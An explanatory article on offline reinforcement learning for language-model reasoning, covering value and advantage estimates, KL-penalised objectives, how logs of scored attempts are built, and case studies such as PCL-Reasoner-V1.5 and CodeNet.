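# Offline reinforcement learning for language model reasoning: training on estimated values without new samples

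## What it means to train reasoning on stored, scored attempts

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system on a fixed record of past decisions and their results, with no new trials during training. For a language model that solves problems in writing, this record, called the log, contains prompts, attempts at answering them (such as worked maths answers or computer programs), and a score for each attempt. Developers collect and score the attempts before training, then adjust the model to make it more likely to write what led to good scores and less likely to write what led to bad ones.

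In most reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward, changes its behaviour a little and acts again, so it keeps learning from new experience generated by its latest version. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a maths model trained offline, describes this online loop as the prevailing way to improve reasoning in language models.

Offline reinforcement learning developed in fields where acting is slow, expensive or dangerous. In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use medicine as an example, since nobody would let a half-trained program treat patients, but hospitals have records of past treatments and their outcomes. Earlier researchers called the same problem batch reinforcement learning. Levine and colleagues preferred "offline" because "batch" can also mean the small set of examples used in a single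 training update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists BCQ, BEAR, CQL, TD3+BC and IQL among the field's major algorithms, all of which aim to control actions that do not appear in the data.

### A solution as a sequence of decisions

A shirt costs $40. The shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% tax. What does the buyer pay? The discount leaves $30, the tax adds $3, and the answer is $33.

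A language model writes its solution one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. In reinforcement learning terms, the *state* is the prompt together with everything written so far, and the *action* is the next piece of text. The new state is the old text with that piece added, so the current state and the action fully determine it. This is not true of tasks with an outside environment. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024) also train on simulated household chores, where the environment's reply to each command becomes part of the next state.

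The *reward* usually comes only at the end, from an evaluator, meaning whatever supplies the scores. In the shirt example, the evaluator can be a short program that returns 1 if the final answer is $33 and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, so a language model is already a policy.

Papers differ on how much text counts as one action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses a single token, while *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses a whole line of reasoning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, was first derived by treating the entire answer as one action. The same model fits all three descriptions, because the probability of a step is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The choice affects how finely training can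 assign credit and blame within an answer. Wang and colleagues object that whole-answer training is too coarse, since a solution's success often depends on a few tokens. Rafailov and colleagues are less concerned, because they show that DPO can also be derived token by token and find that it assigns credit within an answer to some extent in practice.

In the shirt example, it is convenient to work with whole steps. Suppose the starting model opens its solution in one of four ways. The figures are invented, and the third column gives the proportion of correct answers the model would produce if it finished from that opening a very large number of times.

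| First step | Probability | Chance of ending correctly | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "25% off leaves $30" | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.275 |
| B: "25% of 40 is 10, so it costs $10" | 0.30 | 0.1 | −0.425 |
| C: "with tax first, $44" | 0.19 | 0.5 | −0.025 |
| D: "25% off and 10% tax make 15% off, so $34" | 0.01 | 0 | −0.525 |

The *value* of a state, written V(s), is the final score to expect from there onward, for a stated way of continuing. Before the model has written anything, and with the model continuing as it normally does, the value is

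0.50 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.19 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.525.

On its own, then, the model answers the shirt problem correctly slightly more than half the time. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the same expectation after the model takes a particular action, so the third column of the table lists the Q-values of the four openings. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than what was expected before the model took it. For opening A, it is 0.8 − 0.525 = 0.275. The four advantages sum to zero when weighted by the probabilities of their openings, as advantages under a policy always do.

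Setlur and colleagues apply these definitions to maths problems and call a step's advantage its "progress", meaning how much the step changes the chance of a correct final answer. Progress is different from correctness. Opening C contains no mistake, since 25% off $44 is also $33, but its advantage is negative because this model goes wrong half the time after writing it, slightly more often than it does on average. Opening B contains a mistake, but the model still recovers from it one time in ten. A more careful model might finish correctly from C nearly every time, and C's advantage could then be positive. A value therefore depends on both the text and how it is continued, and it means little unless both are specified. Setlur and colleagues accept this and argue that it is better to reward progress than the correctness of each step, because a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps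 to find an answer.

### What the training aims at

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* why maximizing expected reward alone is a poor goal for a language model. If one text scores higher than all others, the policy with the highest expected reward writes only that text. A flawless evaluator would not prevent this, because the goal itself causes it. Researchers have seen the effect as less fluent and less varied writing in tasks from translation to code generation.

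The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from where it started:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over text written by π, of the logarithm of π's probability for the text divided by π_ref's. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to text that π_ref would rarely write. The penalty adds up token by token along a solution.

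Korbak and colleagues describe β as setting how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from the starting model. Suppose training made the model always open with A and changed nothing after the first step. The expected reward would rise from 0.525 to 0.8, a gain of 0.275, and the divergence would be the logarithm of 1/0.50, about 0.69. The penalty is β times the divergence. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.07 and the change is well worth making. With β at 0.5, the penalty is 0.35, which is more than the gain, so the model would do better to stay as it was. The gain and the penalty are equal when β is about 0.40. The penalty is larger for steps the starting model rarely takes, and always opening with D would give a divergence of about 4.6, nearly seven times as much as for A.

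The objective has exactly one best policy, which usually shifts only some of the probability between answers rather than moving all of it to one. *GIST* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this policy token by token. Compared with the reference policy, it gives a token more probability exactly when that token raises the "soft value", a form of value that includes the KL penalty. When scores are 0 or 1, this condition reduces to the token having a positive advantage under the reference policy. In the shirt example, A therefore gains probability and B, C and D lose it for any β, which affects only the size of the changes. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that a small β concentrates the best policy on high-scoring answers, while a large β keeps it close to the reference.

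Papers differ in how they define "value" and in whether they include a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues subtract the expected KL penalty from the value, while Setlur and colleagues use "value" to mean the probability of success. Lu and colleagues' offline method raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones without a KL term. They start from an already strong model and train for 800 steps at a low learning rate, which presumably keeps the trained model close to the original.

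### Which model generates the text, and when

The terms "offline", "off-policy" and "online" overlap in everyday use, but they differ mainly in which model generates the training text and when.

| Setting | When the text appears | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, before training starts | An earlier version of the model, another model, or people |
| Repeated rounds | In bulk, between one round of training and the next | The model as the last round left it |
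| Online | Continually, as training proceeds | The current model |

The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the stored attempts. Training is off-policy when it uses text that the current model did not produce. An off-policy learner may still collect new data. In the classic arrangement that Levine and colleagues describe, each new version of the policy adds its experience to a growing store, and training draws on all of it. Offline training is the extreme case, in which the store stays fixed. Even a log from the starting model is off-policy after the first update, because the model has changed.

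Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, use a single setting, *s*, to vary training between online and offline. They keep two copies of a model, one that generates answers and one that trains, and update the generating copy to match the other every *s* training steps. Training is online when *s* = 1 and offline when the generating copy is never updated. They also tried updating every 5, 10 and 100 steps, which they call semi-online. Repeated rounds are closer to offline training, since the model usually trains on the whole collection before a new one is generated.

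Some authors use "offline" more loosely than this. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) counts it as offline reinforcement learning to generate solutions, keep those that pass a check, train the model to imitate them, and optionally repeat. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) applies the term, in what its authors call a broad sense, to training on solutions that a model generated earlier and a program then ranked. Each round of such training is offline, but a series of rounds is not, because later logs contain text from a model trained on earlier logs. A gain that took five rounds is therefore not evidence of what training on one fixed log can achieve.

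"Without fresh sampling" also describes only the training stage, since someone has to generate the log first. Huang and colleagues drew 32 responses to every prompt from the starting model before training. Lu and colleagues drew eight answers to each of 6,068 hard questions and kept 30,215 scored answers after filtering. Estimating values often requires more sampling. Setlur and colleagues, for instance, estimate how promising a partial solution is by having a model complete it several times and counting the successes, so one stored solution with ten steps can require dozens of extra completions. Offline methods do this sampling once, before training.

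### Reasons for working offline, and the price

Hospitals have to work offline because experimenting could harm patients. A language model can attempt a problem again without harming anyone, using only more computing time, so its developers choose offline training for practical reasons. In online training, the model must generate new solutions, often long ones, before each update, and Shu and colleagues point out that this can take up most of the running time. Rewards may also be hard to reproduce when solutions involve live tools or a changing environment.

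Lu and colleagues also argue that training on a fixed log is more stable. In online training, a fault in the model's updates affects the text it generates next, which is then used for the following update, and training can collapse. A fixed log removes this feedback because the updates don't change the training data. It also lets them try several loss functions or learning rates on the same data, whereas online experiments need newly generated data for each setting.

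A model trained only on a log of stored attempts cannot discover solutions that the log lacks. Suppose there were a fifth way to open the shirt problem, "multiply 40 by 0.825", which almost always ends in $33 but which the starting model never writes. An online learner might stumble on it, be rewarded and write it more often. A learner confined to the log cannot do this, and Shu and colleagues show that further passes over the same data cannot make up for poor coverage, the extent to which the log contains the kinds of solution the trained model would need. Rare openings cause a milder form of the same problem. With eight attempts per question, a log would contain opening D only about 8% of the time, so any estimate of D's value is likely to be guesswork. A guess that is too high can lead to over-optimisation, in which the evaluator's score rises while real quality does not.

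A model trained on stored attempts can learn to do more than copy them. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. From these, it learns to make a soup with onions and carrots, which it has never cooked. A language model can similarly combine steps from different solutions. But nobody scores the new combination during training, so a bad one goes uncorrected.

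This gets worse as the number of steps grows. Levine and colleagues cite a theoretical result for a learner that is given the right action in every recorded state, which is a generous assumption. If it can learn only from the record, the best guaranteed limit on its mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps. If it can also visit states of its own choosing and be given the right actions there, the limit grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The difference arises because a single mistake can lead the learner into a state the record never covered, where it may keep making mistakes until the end, and a long chain of reasoning has many steps where this can happen.

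Researchers disagree about how much this worry applies to language models. Lu and colleagues concede that the best examples in the log generally limit what offline training can achieve, and they recommend it for models that are already strong. They suspect that the mismatch between log and model matters less for these models, because training changes only a small part of them. Lanchantin and colleagues report less encouraging results. On a set of 500 maths problems, offline DPO raised accuracy from 47.4% to 53.7%, while the semi-online and online runs all reached between 57% and 59%. They tested only one offline algorithm on one model of 8 billion parameters, so the shortfall may be partly due to DPO as well as to the fixed log. Still, refreshing the text only once every hundred steps was enough to close the gap.

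## Collecting and scoring the attempts

To build a log, developers choose the prompts, the source of the attempts, and how many attempts to collect. They then score the attempts and discard some. Training adds nothing to the log, so a poor choice at any step is hard to correct.

### Choosing the prompts

A set of attempts shows what separates good reasoning from bad only if some succeed and others fail. When scores are 0 or 1 and a model solves a question with probability p, the variance of its scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.02 at p = 0.02 or 0.98. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) proposes making a few pilot attempts at each question during online training, then using the rest of the sampling attempts only on questions whose success rate falls in a chosen range. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), a report on training one reasoning model, describes a similar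 filter applied once, before reinforcement learning begins. The model tries each question five times, and the developers keep the questions it solves one to four times.

Five attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate on a question. A model that solves a question 2% of the time will fail all five attempts about 90% of the time, so the lower limit removes most questions the model can barely solve along with those it can't solve at all. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* recommends keeping hard questions with rare successes, because the success rate may rise as online training continues. A fixed log gets no new attempts, so such a question helps only if one of its stored attempts succeeded.

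Failures matter less for imitation, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on building data for imitation. Selecting questions that a language model rated as difficult, or answered at length, worked better than using the filters common for pre-training text. Taking questions from the best one or two sources also worked better than mixing eight or sixteen. But easy questions can be useful too. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on only 444 questions, each of which it could already solve at least seven times out of eight. It improved about as much as with 3,000 random questions. Their explanation is that the model learned mainly step-by-step reasoning, rather than new facts, from another model's worked answers.

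### Choosing who writes the attempts

The model's own attempts show its usual behavior, including its typical mistakes, but they rarely solve questions beyond its ability. A stronger model can solve more of those questions, though perhaps in a style that is hard for the weaker one to learn. Human attempts may already exist in large numbers, and their quality doesn't depend on the model.

In an early comparison, *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that models learned more from self-generated solutions than from those of much stronger models. They first trained 7-billion-parameter models on solutions by GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then sampled each trained model 100 times per problem, kept up to four correct solutions, and trained the original model on those. This worked about as well as training on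 twice as many problems with the stronger models' solutions. With one solution per problem in both cases, self-generated solutions were still better by more than one percentage point. The original model already gave these solutions a higher probability, and Setlur and colleagues suggest that it therefore needed to memorise them less. However, the models that wrote them had already learned from the stronger models' solutions, so the experiment is better evidence for using a model's own attempts after such data than for using them instead of it.

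*Hint Tuning* (2026) also reports markedly better results from training a model on its own reasoning than on reasoning from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning from other models more widely, pairing 11 teacher models with five student models. One 7-billion-parameter student averaged 52.0% on four maths benchmarks after imitating an 8-billion-parameter teacher, but 47.3% after imitating DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 was the better problem-solver. Guha and colleagues likewise found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although QwQ-32B had lower benchmark scores.

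Familiarity alone does not explain these results, because Yang and colleagues found that answers to which the student already gave high probability often improved it little. The best answers used tokens to which the student gave fairly low probability but which still ranked near the top of its options. Dividing the average rank of an answer's tokens by their average negative log-probability gave a measure that correlated strongly with performance after training (0.86 on average, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking). The comparison did not train any student on its own answers, so it does not show whether self-generated data is better than a well-matched teacher's.

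### Deciding how many attempts to collect

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts include at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 2%, eight attempts give 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%.

| Chance of solving the problem once | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 48% | 92% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 97% | over 99% |
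| 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

With eight attempts per problem, a log would contain no correct answer to 85% of the problems that the model solves 2% of the time. It would take 149 attempts per problem to reduce that share to below 5%. Even a log that contains one correct answer to a problem may lack the approach that would work on similar problems.

With a fixed compute budget, more attempts per prompt means fewer prompts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound under which more prompts are strongly preferable when every attempt takes the same compute. If processing a new prompt takes a lot of compute, it makes sense to sample more attempts per prompt, but the best number grows only as the two-thirds power of the ratio of compute for processing a prompt to compute for generating an answer. Reasoning models write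 long answers to short questions, so this increase should usually be small.

In practice, the balance between prompts and attempts per prompt may matter less than the theory suggests. Yu and colleagues compared training on the correct answers from 500 prompts with 128 attempts each and from 16,000 prompts with four each, and found nearly the same average maths accuracy. Guha and colleagues found that collecting up to 16 answers per question was an effective way to enlarge a dataset. Both results come from imitation training, and neither shows that four attempts are enough for questions that a model nearly always gets wrong.

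Developers can also vary the number of attempts per question. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a method that samples answers to each question in stages, stopping once an answer is correct or it reaches a maximum number of stages. The method was designed for online training, but developers could also use it to collect more attempts at hard questions for a log. Because sampling stops just after a success, the proportion of correct answers in the log will tend to overstate how often the model succeeds. This matters if developers later use that proportion to estimate values.

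### Scoring

For maths, the evaluator that checks the final answer can be a short program, as in the shirt example, or a language model, which can recognise the same answer in a different form. For code, the evaluator runs tests and can penalise some kinds of failure more than others. In *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026) give a program a score of +1 if it passes every test, −0.1 if it runs but fails a test, −0.5 if it takes too long, −0.6 if it crashes and −1 if it does not compile.

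Checking only the final answer accepts solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Setlur and colleagues tested how much harm this does by inserting misleading steps into solutions that still ended correctly. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that wrote the originals, and often produced more misleading steps itself. They also found that adding more self-generated solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and made results worse on grade-school maths. They attribute this to bad steps that the answer check missed.

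Stricter checking also leaves less data. In an experiment on multiple-choice questions about dates, *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) compared training on solutions that had the right answer with training on a smaller set whose reasoning people had also approved. The larger set gave results 5–11% better. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of verifying and filtering answers for imitation, and none improved results significantly. A simple check is therefore often enough for imitation, though its errors become more serious once training optimises hard against the scores.

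### Filtering, and what to do with wrong attempts

A common filter drops every question whose attempts all received the same score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used online method, does this automatically because it subtracts the question's average score from each attempt's score, which leaves zero when the scores are identical. A method that uses raw scores of +1 and −1 still trains on these questions unless they are filtered out. When every attempt is wrong, it lowers the probability of all of them without any indication of what should replace them.

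Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in online training in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. Dropping questions whose attempts were all correct or all wrong raised the average score of a simple raw-score method from 53.9% to 56.4% on one model and from 24.2% to 28.5% on another, which was about the same as GRPO. They traced most of GRPO's advantage to removing the questions with only wrong answers.

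The filter also makes hard questions look easier than they are. If a model solves a question 2% of the time and attempts it eight times, the filter keeps the question only if at least one attempt is correct. The recorded success rate is then at least 12.5%, more than six times the true rate.

Whether to keep wrong attempts at the remaining questions depends on how training uses them. Setlur and colleagues first paired correct and incorrect solutions at random for DPO, which worked no better than imitation. They then found the step in each wrong solution from which the model was least likely to recover, and trained against the solution up to that point. This improved results as much as having eight times as many problems with borrowed solutions. Finding the step required extra completions from many points in each solution, so the gain came from both the additional sampling and the wrong attempts.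 *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) suggests that ordinary pairs are also weak because many wrong answers are too easy to tell from right ones. DPO worked better with plausible wrong answers written by a model trained to produce them.

Yu and colleagues trained models to imitate wrong solutions. They had a 4-billion-parameter model make 16 attempts at each of 3,000 maths problems, then trained separate copies of several models on the 22,222 correct answers and the 25,778 wrong ones. On maths benchmarks, the copies trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. When only 512 correct solutions were used, adding five wrong ones for each raised one small model's accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%. Part of that gain may come from more training, because the larger set had six times as many examples per pass over the data.

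A wrong solution can contain many sound steps and one slip in arithmetic, which helps explain why imitating it can work. But most models in these experiments were base models that had not yet learned to reason at length, and a model that already does so would have less to gain. The benefit may also depend on the test. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on wrong answers to general-knowledge questions scored 38.4% on maths, against 35.4% after training on correct ones. On general reasoning, which was closer to the training data, training on wrong answers led to a lower score, 52.1% against 54.4%.

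### A log written by the model: PCL-Reasoner-V1.5

Lu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate 666,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-0528. The resulting model, PCL-Reasoner-V1, generated the log of attempts used in the next stage. Setlur and colleagues had tested the same order, training a model first on solutions from another source and then on its own attempts.

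The questions came from a public collection that already included up to eight correct DeepSeek answers for each. Lu and colleagues removed questions whose answers averaged under 32,000 tokens and those that DeepSeek had answered correctly all eight times. PCL-Reasoner-V1 then attempted each of the remaining 6,068 questions eight times, producing 48,544 answers. The language model Qwen3-32B compared each one with the known answer and scored it +1 if they matched and −1 if they didn't.

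They then dropped questions on which all eight attempts were right or all were wrong. This mattered because their loss uses raw scores rather than comparing each answer with the average for its question. They cite Xiong and colleagues for this filter, although that paper's evidence comes from online training. They also removed correct answers longer than 48,000 tokens so the model would not learn to favour length. The final log had 30,215 answers, about 62% of the original number, of which 14,512 were correct and 15,703 wrong. They trained on this log for about 3.4 passes to produce PCL-Reasoner-V1.5.

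| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 85.7% | 90.9% | 22,535 | 30,560 |
| AIME 2025 | 84.2% | 85.6% | 25,993 | 39,835 |

AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition, and each year's test has 30 problems. The gain for 2024 is therefore about one and a half problems, and the gain for 2025 is less than half a problem. Lu and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem, which reduces the effect of luck in individual answers but does not make the 30 problems representative. Xiong and colleagues left AIME 2024 out of their evaluation because its results were too noisy.

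Answers became 36% longer on the 2024 test and 53% longer on the 2025 test, despite the filter against very long correct answers. Accuracy improved most among answers that needed more than 32,000 tokens. Lu and colleagues had picked questions with long solutions, which may have encouraged longer answers. They interpret the extra length as more thorough reasoning. But the trained model also used more computation per problem, and they did not compare the two models at equal length.

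Lu and colleagues claim that their method is more stable and efficient than GRPO, but they tested neither claim, because they did not run GRPO from the same starting model on the same questions. Instead, they compare their model with published scores, including those of Skywork-OR1-32B, which was trained with online reinforcement learning and scored 82.2% and 73.3% on the two tests. PCL-Reasoner-V1 had already beaten both scores before its offline stage began, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether offline training works better than online training. They also did not train a copy of the model on only the 14,512 correct answers, which would have shown whether the wrong ones helped.

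### A log written by people: CodeNet

Wu and colleagues built their log from CodeNet, a collection of about 14 million human-written programs for some 4,000 problems, with a record of whether each program worked. They therefore didn't need a model to generate attempts, which is especially useful when the model being trained is weak. The smaller of their two models, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B, solved only 0.06% of interview-level problems per attempt. At that rate, eight attempts per problem would produce a working program for about one in every 200 problems.

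Some problems in CodeNet have no solutions and others have 27,000, and correct programs greatly outnumber wrong ones. Wu and colleagues used only Python programs and kept at most 50 correct ones per problem. They trained on groups of four programs for the same problem, with at least one correct and one wrong program in each group. This excluded problems that nobody had solved, which are usually the hardest.

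The table shows the percentage of problems that the larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, solved in a single attempt (pass@1). APPS+ has three levels of difficulty, while MBPP has simple Python problems. The offline column gives results for the version that scores each program relative to the others in its group.

| Problems | Starting model | Imitation | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
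| APPS+, introductory | 4.50 | 9.21 | 7.72 |
| APPS+, interview | 7.01 | 11.30 | 12.14 |
| APPS+, competition | 1.42 | 1.38 | 2.67 |
| MBPP | 64.4 | 63.2 | 64.0 |

Offline training did best on competition problems. With ten attempts per problem, it raised the proportion solved at least once from 8.22% to 11.54%, while imitation lowered it to 6.29%. The gain is only about three more problems in a hundred, and Wu and colleagues give no error bars. On introductory problems, imitation did clearly better than offline training. On MBPP, neither method improved the 7B model, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its already strong performance.

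The 0.5B model benefited less from the scores. Imitation raised its result on introductory problems from 0.03% to 1.94%, while the offline version in the table reached only 0.07%. Another offline version works much like imitation because it gives every program a positive weight, with larger weights for better programs. It did much better, reaching 1.67% on introductory problems and 2.15% on interview problems, where imitation reached 1.87%.

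A follow-up by some of the same researchers casts doubt on the idea that the 7B model was already too good at MBPP to improve. In the first study, the team trained only a small set of parameters added to the model. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained all of the model's parameters on 8,321 CodeNet programs. Its MBPP score rose from 64% to 79% after one pass, then fell to zero by the tenth. They did not test imitation on the same programs, so the gain may have come more from exposure to the code than from the scores. They also used MBPP results to choose the best learning rate and stopping point, so a fresh test might show a lower peak.

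Their result for the 0.5B model is harder to interpret. Its score on MBPP rose from 0% to 48%, but Wu and colleagues had measured the same starting model at 36.2%. In the examples that Anand and colleagues print, the untrained model repeats the task and then writes unrelated words, so much of the apparent improvement may come from learning to respond with a program at all. They also replaced the stored programs with different ones for the same problems and trained further, which raised the score from 42% to 46%. However, the settings that produced the 42% were apparently the same ones that produced 48% in the main experiment, so the four-point gain could easily be due to chance.

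## Estimating the value of an unfinished solution

A log records one score for each finished attempt, but for training we need to know which steps led to that score. Suppose the model starts an attempt at the shirt problem with B, "it costs $10", then corrects the mistake and ends at $33. The attempt scores 1, just like an attempt with no mistake. If training raises the probability of every step in the attempt, the model becomes more likely to write B.

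Developers estimate the value after each step to separate the recovery from the mistake. When the only reward comes at the end, a step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. The value in this attempt might start at 0.525, fall to 0.1 after B, rise to 0.95 after the correction and end at 1. The advantages are then −0.425, +0.85 and +0.05, which add up to 0.475, the final score minus the starting value. The estimates therefore divide the attempt's result among its steps.

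### Completing the solution several times

The most direct method is to have a model finish the partial solution K times and average the scores of the finished answers, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) points out that this method suits language unusually well, because a language model can resume from any point given the preceding text. Most reinforcement learning environments cannot return to a chosen point in the middle of an attempt.

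The estimate's standard error, its typical distance from the true value, is √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the true chance of success and K is the number of completions. With eight completions and a 50% chance of success, the standard error is about 0.18. Halving it takes four times as many completions.

In the shirt example, the model succeeds 80% of the time after opening A and 50% of the time after C. With eight completions from each, A has the higher estimate about 85% of the time, the two tie 9% of the time, and C has the higher estimate 6% of the time. Developers need 19 completions from each for the gap of 0.3 to exceed two standard errors. Smaller differences require far more completions. To tell with similar confidence that C is slightly worse than the model's average of 0.525, developers would need about 3,200 completions from C and the same number from the start of the problem.

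The computation required also grows with the number of positions. Lu and colleagues' log, for example, has 30,215 answers. Estimating values at ten positions in each, with eight completions per position, would take about 2.4 million completions. That is 80 completions per answer, although a completion that starts partway through is shorter than a full answer.

Training can tolerate more noise than these figures suggest. The errors have no consistent direction, so they partly cancel when training averages over many steps. VinePPO, which makes these estimates during online training, normally uses nine completions per step. Kazemnejad and colleagues also tried one and three. Accuracy improved with more completions, but even small numbers worked well. Noise does more damage when developers use the estimates to pick out individual steps.

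*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit within an answer, adds that the average is unbiased only for the stated sampling method. If developers change the sampling temperature (how random the model's choices are) or cut answers off sooner, they estimate a different value.

### Finding the steps that matter

When Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated advantages on a sample of competition maths problems, most steps hardly changed the chance of success. Spreading completions evenly along a solution therefore uses most of them on steps that make little difference.

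*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes pivotal token search, a method that concentrates the effort where the chance of success changes. The search estimates the chance of success before and after a stretch of text. If the two estimates differ by less than a chosen threshold, it leaves the stretch alone. Otherwise it splits the stretch and repeats the test on each part, down to single tokens. A token that sharply changes the chance of success is called "pivotal".

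Phi-4's developers turned these pivotal tokens into training pairs for DPO. Each pair consists of two possible next tokens for the same unfinished solution, a preferred one that raises the chance of success and a rejected one that lowers it. They used only questions that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard ones. The dataset had about 250,000 examples, more than half of them general multiple-choice questions.

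The report gives the example of a maths solution by GPT-4o that initially had a 31% chance of success. Writing the word "negative" made success likely, but a later token, "(a", lowered the chance again. GPT-4o had given "(a" a probability of only 0.12. If the whole solution had been the preferred answer in an ordinary DPO pair, training would have strongly reinforced "(a", because unlikely tokens in preferred answers produce a strong signal. In another example, the model could either cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator separately. The second method is valid, like opening C in the shirt problem, but this model was more reliable when it cross-multiplied.

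The search can miss a pivotal token if the chance of success rises and then falls by a similar amount within one stretch. It can also report tokens that have no effect, because it works from estimates. This is unlikely to happen by chance in the GPT-4o example, which used 529 completions after every token and a threshold of 0.2. With eight completions on each side and a true success rate of 50%, a token with no effect would pass the same threshold 45% of the time.

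### Searching a tree of continuations

Monte Carlo tree search also estimates values by trying continuations, but it uses early results to decide which ones to try next. *Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses this search to estimate values for reasoning steps, then trains a model on those values. Each node of the search tree is a partial solution, and each branch adds a reasoning step.

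The search repeats a short cycle:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the question, it moves down the tree by choosing at each node the step with the highest Q(s, a) + c · π(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)). Here Q is the step's average result so far, π is the model's probability for it, N(s) and N(s′) count visits to the current node and to the node the step leads to, and c sets how much to favour steps with few visits.
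2. *Expansion.* At the edge of the tree, it adds the steps that the model considers most probable.
3. *Evaluation and back-up.* When a solution ends, its score passes back up to the question. Each node along the way updates its visit count and its value, which is the average of the values below it weighted by visits.

Suppose that in ten attempts at the shirt problem, the search has tried A six times with five successes, B three times with none, and C once without success. If c is 1, A's selection score is 0.83 + 0.23 = 1.06, against 0.30 for C and 0.24 for B, so the search returns to A. If A continues to succeed 80% of the time, the search will not try C again until about the 80th visit. Until then, C's estimated value will be 0, although its true value is 0.5. A larger c would bring the search back to C sooner but leave fewer visits for A.

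A search tree gives good value estimates on the branches it visits often and poor ones elsewhere. Its values also tend to be higher than those from plain completions, because the search concentrates its visits on continuations that have worked. These values estimate how well the model does when the search guides it, and the same model will usually do worse without it.

Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 80 iterations per question, with at most five branches at a node and a depth of eight steps. When they varied the number of iterations, using more than 40 generally gave better results after training. Using too few reduced performance more on grade-school problems than on competition problems. They suggest that simpler tasks require finer distinctions between steps. This would fit the arithmetic above, since small differences in value take many more samples to detect.

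### Predicting the score with a value model

A log already contains some information about the value of its partial solutions, because it records how each attempt ended. A value model learns to predict that ending from the text so far. Zhang and colleagues tested this alternative to tree search by training a model V to minimise

(1/n) Σ (V(s_t) − r)²

over the n partial solutions in each attempt, where r is the attempt's final score. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average score, so with enough data V approaches the behaviour policy's chance of success. Training the model requires no text beyond the log.

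A long partial solution almost never occurs twice word for word. A log may contain many attempts that begin the same way, but each longer prefix usually has only one recorded ending, scored 0 or 1. The value model therefore has to use similar prefixes to estimate the chance of success, such as 70% after a particular line of algebra. Completing the solution many times from that point would measure the chance directly, but offline training doesn't generate new samples.

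Many developers combine the two methods. They generate completions from many partial solutions, then train a model to predict the average results so that it can quickly estimate the value of new text. This is often called a process reward model because it scores a solution's steps as well as its result. Despite the name, a model trained on completions predicts the chance of success, not whether each step is correct. Wang and colleagues treat these models as a special case of the value function in their own offline method.

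When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on values from each source, the tree-search values gave better results than the value model's. This comparison of final performance doesn't directly measure the accuracy of either set of values. The search also benefited from much more generated text.

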